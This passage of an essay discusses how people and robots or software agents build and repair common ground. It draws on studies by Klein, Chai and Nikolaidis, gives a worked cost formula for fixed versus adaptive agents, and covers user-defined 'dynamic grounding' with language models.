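Klein and colleagues hold that no amount of procedure or documentation can entirely prevent breakdowns in common ground. Partners keep losing common ground as they work, because each has different information and interprets it differently. In one case, an airline dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead of a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami and arranged a new route. He briefed the captain and got approval from air traffic control, but the next control centre put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain agreed because he assumed that the centre knew about the storms, but its controllers did not have complete weather data for the area. The dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other aircraft, didn't know that anyone had reconsidered the route. The storms trapped the aircraft, and when it began to run low on fuel, the crew flew through them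 to land in Miami. All of these partners were people, so even partners who can adapt flexibly are not guaranteed to avoid such a breakdown.

The best reply is that many tasks are much narrower than a flight. A lift designer can list nearly everything a passenger might need to tell the lift. Dafoe and colleagues note that computers already cooperate through fixed protocols in particular fields such as online commerce. In tasks like these, any gaps in the code may be too rare to matter much. But the lift still has an alarm button that connects the passenger to a person, and someone who meets a gap once in ten years will have had little practice in dealing with it.

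Designers can also do some of the repair work beforehand. The navigation company could add a "least confusing" option that picks the route with the fewest turns. This might suit a stranger, but somebody who grew up in the town might find the back streets past their old school easier than a new ring road. Designers can't know in advance what each traveller remembers.

Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, also assigns the remaining work to the user. His Downstream Principle holds that the agent on the receiving end has the final say over the outcome and is therefore responsible for it, so people who rely on a chatbot take on the risk of a bad answer. The principle is most convincing when the user could have chosen another system, which a nurse can't do if the hospital owns only one kind of robot. Burgess says that a system may be flawed by design when its users have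 no alternative, and he leaves moral blame out of his theory. His principle therefore helps explain who ends up doing the work, but doesn't settle who should do it.

Almost by definition, a limited agent cannot repair a gap in the agreed signals, but those signals can include warnings of trouble. Klein and colleagues describe software agents that notify their teammates when they can no longer do their part, so programmers need fewer special rules for each kind of failure. But a nurse who receives such a signal still has to work out how to respond. Burgess mentions home assistants that respond to simple instructions but fail on "turn the light off and close the blinds". The assistant doesn't learn from the failure, so the owner learns to give two separate commands.

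The argument also leaves out the work that a fixed code saves people. An agency nurse on the ward for a single night has no time to develop conventions with anybody, but a fixed code lets her start at once. Klein and colleagues note that some teams whose members are far apart or come from different cultures, as on international peacekeeping missions, deliberately simplify their plans because they know they can't manage complex interactions. When partners change often, fixed procedures may therefore reduce the total adapting people have to do, even though people deal with every gap in them.

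### When people don't know there is a gap

People can repair a gap only if they notice it. The pilots whose flight computer had deleted their altitude limits mostly noticed too late. In *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Chai, She and colleagues (2014) studied how a robot's replies affect whether people notice. They put a NAO robot and a person in front of a table with ten everyday objects. Six had secret names that the person had to teach the robot, for example that the green cup was called Bill.

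The researchers controlled how many of the objects the robot could recognise. It failed to recognise 10 or 30 per cent of them in the easier scenes, and 60 or 90 per cent in the harder ones. They also gave it two ways of replying. With low effort, it pointed at an object and said something like "Got it". With high effort, it also described what it had understood, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric." A task ended when the person believed the robot had learned all six names, or when the robot had learned nothing for three minutes. Twenty-four people did four tasks each.

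| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easier scenes: tasks that people believed they had completed | 17 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Harder scenes: tasks that people believed they had completed | 14 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Easier scenes: names the robot had learned in those tasks | 3.5 of 6 | 3.7 of 6 |
| Harder scenes: names the robot had learned in those tasks | 2.4 of 6 | 3.7 of 6 |

In the harder scenes, people working with the low-effort robot believed they had succeeded more than half the time, but the robot had learned fewer than half of the names. "Got it" sounds the same whether the robot has the right object or the wrong one, but when the robot described the object, people could notice a mistake.

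This may not explain the whole drop in completed tasks. When the robot itself introduced objects into the conversation, its software was less accurate at identifying which object the person meant. In the harder scenes, accuracy fell from 74 to 61 per cent. Some of the high-effort conversations may therefore have stalled because the robot failed to identify the right object, not because people had noticed its mistakes.

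The effect of effort on the number of names learned was also uncertain (p = 0.083). The researchers then repeated the 53 unfinished tasks with a hidden person correcting how the robot interpreted people's speech. In the harder scenes, the robot learned 4.5 names with high effort and 3.25 with low effort, while in the easier scenes low effort did about as well as high effort. The difference between the two kinds of scene was statistically significant, but it was based on only 28 tasks that people believed they had completed. Even in the best condition, the robot had learned fewer than five names on average when people thought it had learned six, so its descriptions did not remove the false belief.

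### Why an agent that adapts can be harder to work with

An agent that can change its signals or behaviour could repair some gaps itself. But Klein and colleagues warn that making agents more adaptable also makes them less predictable. They add that the more a system adapts on its own initiative to how its operator works, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in return, because the changes could be confusing.

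Suppose a nurse has learned to come to the desk when the hospital robot pauses there. The robot's software has recorded that she usually stands by the medicine cupboard, so the robot starts pausing there instead. Each has adapted to what the other used to do, so she now waits at the desk while the robot waits at the cupboard. After a few such mix-ups, she may sensibly stop trying to learn the robot's habits and just look for it whenever she needs something.

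Another layer of software does not necessarily solve this. Some researchers have built systems that adjust the limits on an agent's behaviour as circumstances change, without involving a person. Klein and colleagues point out that the component making the adjustments has its own limits. With such a system, the nurse would have to predict both the robot and the software that changes its rules.

Klein and colleagues base this warning on reasoning and report no experiment that tests it. The warning applies more to some kinds of adaptation than to others. If the robot learns to take the route the pharmacist expects, it becomes more predictable to her, though perhaps less so to a visitor. The danger is greatest when the person cannot tell that the agent has changed, or why.

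The mix-up at the desk also happened because both partners changed at once. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines "co-adaptation" as a process in which at least two partners change their behaviour or their mental models concurrently. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) describe co-learning as alternating between two stages. The partners first adapt to the task and to each other, then communicate to sustain what has worked. In the second stage, the nurse might tell the robot to keep using the desk. This would make the habit, which either of them might otherwise change, a convention they can rely on.

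### When does the extra learning pay off?

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of building common ground from the variable cost of using it. Children, for example, spend years learning a language, and this makes communication cheaper and richer later in life. How complex a shared code should be depends on the setting, since a large investment makes sense only if the partners will use it enough. A simple formula can show the trade-off if it also includes the cost of repair:

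Total time = L + n × [(1 − p) × e + p × r]

Here L is the time it takes to build the common ground, n is the number of exchanges, and e is the time for an exchange that needs no repair. The share of exchanges that need repair is p, and each of these takes time r instead of e. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Fixed code | Adaptive agent | Adaptive agent that confuses people |
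|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time (L) | 600 seconds | 1,800 seconds | 1,800 seconds |
| Exchange that works (e) | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Share needing repair (p) | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Exchange that needs repair (r) | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Average exchange | 7.9 seconds | 5.16 seconds | 8.64 seconds |
| Total after 100 exchanges | 1,390 seconds | 2,316 seconds | 2,664 seconds |
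| Total after 1,000 exchanges | 8,500 seconds | 6,960 seconds | 10,440 seconds |

With the fixed code, an average exchange takes 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 120 = 7.9 seconds, most of it spent on repair. The adaptive agent takes 1,200 seconds longer to learn but saves 2.74 seconds per exchange, so it makes up that time after about 438 exchanges. A nurse who deals with the robot ten times a shift would reach that point in her 44th shift, but a visitor would never deal with it often enough to get there.

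If the agent's changing behaviour raises the share of repairs from 1 to 4 per cent, its average exchange takes longer than the fixed code's, so it never saves time overall. The limit is about 3.4 per cent, and the number of exchanges needed before the agent saves time rises sharply as the share approaches it. The agent needs about 760 exchanges at 2 per cent and about 2,860 at 3 per cent. A designer who slightly overestimates how well people will follow the changes could therefore make the wrong choice.

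The result also depends on how long a repair takes. If it took only 30 seconds, the fixed code would average 3.4 seconds per exchange and the original adaptive agent 4.26, so the fixed code would always take less time. If a repair took ten minutes, the adaptive agent would save time overall after about 55 exchanges. The extra learning is most worthwhile where misunderstandings take a long time to repair, provided the agent does prevent them.

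Each new partner has to go through the learning again, so the fixed code is a better choice when staff change often. People also have to learn a fixed code only once, because they can use it with every robot that shares it.

The formula leaves out some of the time and effort that coordination takes. Klein and colleagues list the time partners lose waiting for each other, the effort of handovers, the work they waste when a change of direction hasn't reached everyone, and the difficulty of finding a fault when several parties are involved. The last two can make a repair take far longer than 120 seconds. The formula also doesn't count misunderstandings that nobody notices. Chai's low-effort robot would score as very efficient because its misunderstandings would go unnoticed until somebody asked it to fetch Bill.

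### Experiments in which both partners can give way

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) presents a method for deciding when a robot should adapt to a person and when it should encourage the person to adapt. In one task, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. One way of doing this is better than the other, and the person may start with the worse one. If the person and robot push in opposite directions with equal force, the table doesn't move.

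The robot's software estimates the person's adaptability, α, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's way of doing the task once they see what it is. To keep the calculation manageable, the model assumes that people respond only to the robot's last few moves.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. The joystick moves the arm only if the software responds to it, so software designed only to maximise performance would ignore the person and always pick up the better bottle. The researchers therefore added a penalty for each step in which the arm appears to pursue a different goal from the person's.

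In an invented example of the penalty, the right-hand bottle is worth 10 points and the left-hand one 6. Reaching either takes ten steps, and each step of disagreement subtracts 1 point. The person is steering left, and the software assigns equal probability to their being adaptable (α = 0.8) and stubborn (α = 0).

- If the arm goes left at once, the score is 6.
- If it goes right whatever the person does, the expected score is 8.75 with an adaptable person and 0 with a stubborn one, or about 4.4 on average.
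- If it goes right for one step and then gives way unless the person follows, the expected score is 6.6. There is a 40 per cent chance of scoring 9 and a 60 per cent chance of scoring 5, ignoring the extra distance for turning back.

The trial step is worth taking because it helps the software estimate whether the person is adaptable. If the person keeps steering left, the probability that they are adaptable drops from 50 to 17 per cent, and giving way is clearly better. The step also has to be legible, because a move straight ahead would suit either bottle and give the person nothing to respond to.

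In an experiment with 51 people, the team performed significantly better with this method than when the robot always followed the person's preference, and people's trust in the robot stayed high. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar benefits in collaborative manipulation and social navigation, and attributes the improvement to the large number of users who adapted to the robot. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) modelled how people's expectations of a robot's capabilities change over time, so that the robot could choose between revealing a capability and doing whatever was best given what the person already knew. Teams did significantly better with this model than with policies that assumed the person would adapt completely.

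These results count against the strongest form of the worry that people stop adapting to an agent that adapts to them. Many participants changed their minds even though the robot could also change course. But the task was short, and the robot only had to choose between insisting and giving way. Klein warned about systems that gradually adjust to a person's working style, and those may be much harder to follow.

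The researchers also assumed that the robot knew which goal was better. If it were wrong, it would lead the most adaptable people to the worse bottle, and their trust would make them easier to mislead. On a ward, the nurse may know something the robot doesn't, such as that a patient has just changed beds.

### Can users set the terms?

Language models weaken the premise that an agent can communicate only through a code of agreed signals. Vaithilingam, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Imagining a Future of Designing with AI*, observe that designers have traditionally decided how people communicate with software, and users have had to learn it. A new programmer, for example, has to accept a programming language as it is, and only later can she add functions and libraries that bring it closer to her own way of thinking.

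Vaithilingam and colleagues think language models could reverse this, a possibility they call dynamic grounding. The user would choose whatever notation suits her at the moment, and the model would interpret it. She might explain an algorithm in rough code one day and sketch a tree diagram the next to show how to improve it. The model could answer with a version of the diagram that she can edit. Some notations would keep their meaning for one conversation and others for a whole project, as when mathematicians define a symbol at an early meeting and use it from then on.

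They think the model should sometimes push back on the user's terms, because a designer's first idea is often poor. They cite Jehn, who found that disagreement can help groups with unfamiliar problems but not with routine tasks. An assistant might therefore question the whole concept of a game, but not the colour of a button. Like the robot with the table, it would have to judge when to insist and when to give way.

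Vaithilingam and colleagues propose this idea through a story about a child who designs a game with an imaginary tool, which they did not build or test with users. They acknowledge that current interfaces may use these possibilities badly or not at all. In the matching games, pairs made up of a person and a language model did poorly, which suggests that a model may fail to take up a user's terms even when it can read them. Personal notations also create work for other people. A colleague who opens the project a month later may not know what the diagram meant, much as an agent can misread an outdated project file.

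Others think people and machines will remain unequal partners and that designers should plan for this. Klein and colleagues describe a basic asymmetry between people's and machines' ability to coordinate. They report that Billings and Woods doubt the value of machines that monitor a person's state and adjust to it, partly because of this asymmetry. William Clancey goes further and objects to calling such work "collaboration". He thinks a true collaborator needs personal projects, not just a task, so he prefers to call agents "assistants".

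Some models of human-robot interaction give the person and the robot the same parts for perceiving, deciding and acting. An asymmetric model gives them different parts. Any two people also differ, but they can usually assume that they have similar senses and share many conventions. Chai's robot faced the same table as its partner but could not recognise the same objects. A robot's manufacturer can also change its behaviour from outside, while a nurse working with it believes she is dealing only with the machine. An asymmetric model shows designers these differences, which they might otherwise overlook and give the robot a human manner that leads people to expect human abilities.

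The prediction that this inequality will last is harder to defend now that models interpret language much better than Klein and colleagues expected. But the inequality doesn't depend on the machine being less capable than the person. A model that reads faster and knows more than the programmer still has different information and makes different mistakes, so she can't safely predict what it will do by imagining herself in its place.

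Dynamic grounding and lasting asymmetry are compatible, because choosing the terms is a different job from checking that the other party has understood them. A traveller can now ask a language model for "the least confusing route", and a good model may ask which landmarks they know. The traveller no longer has to choose among three unsuitable options, but still has to check the route, since the model may have assumed that they know a junction they have never seen.
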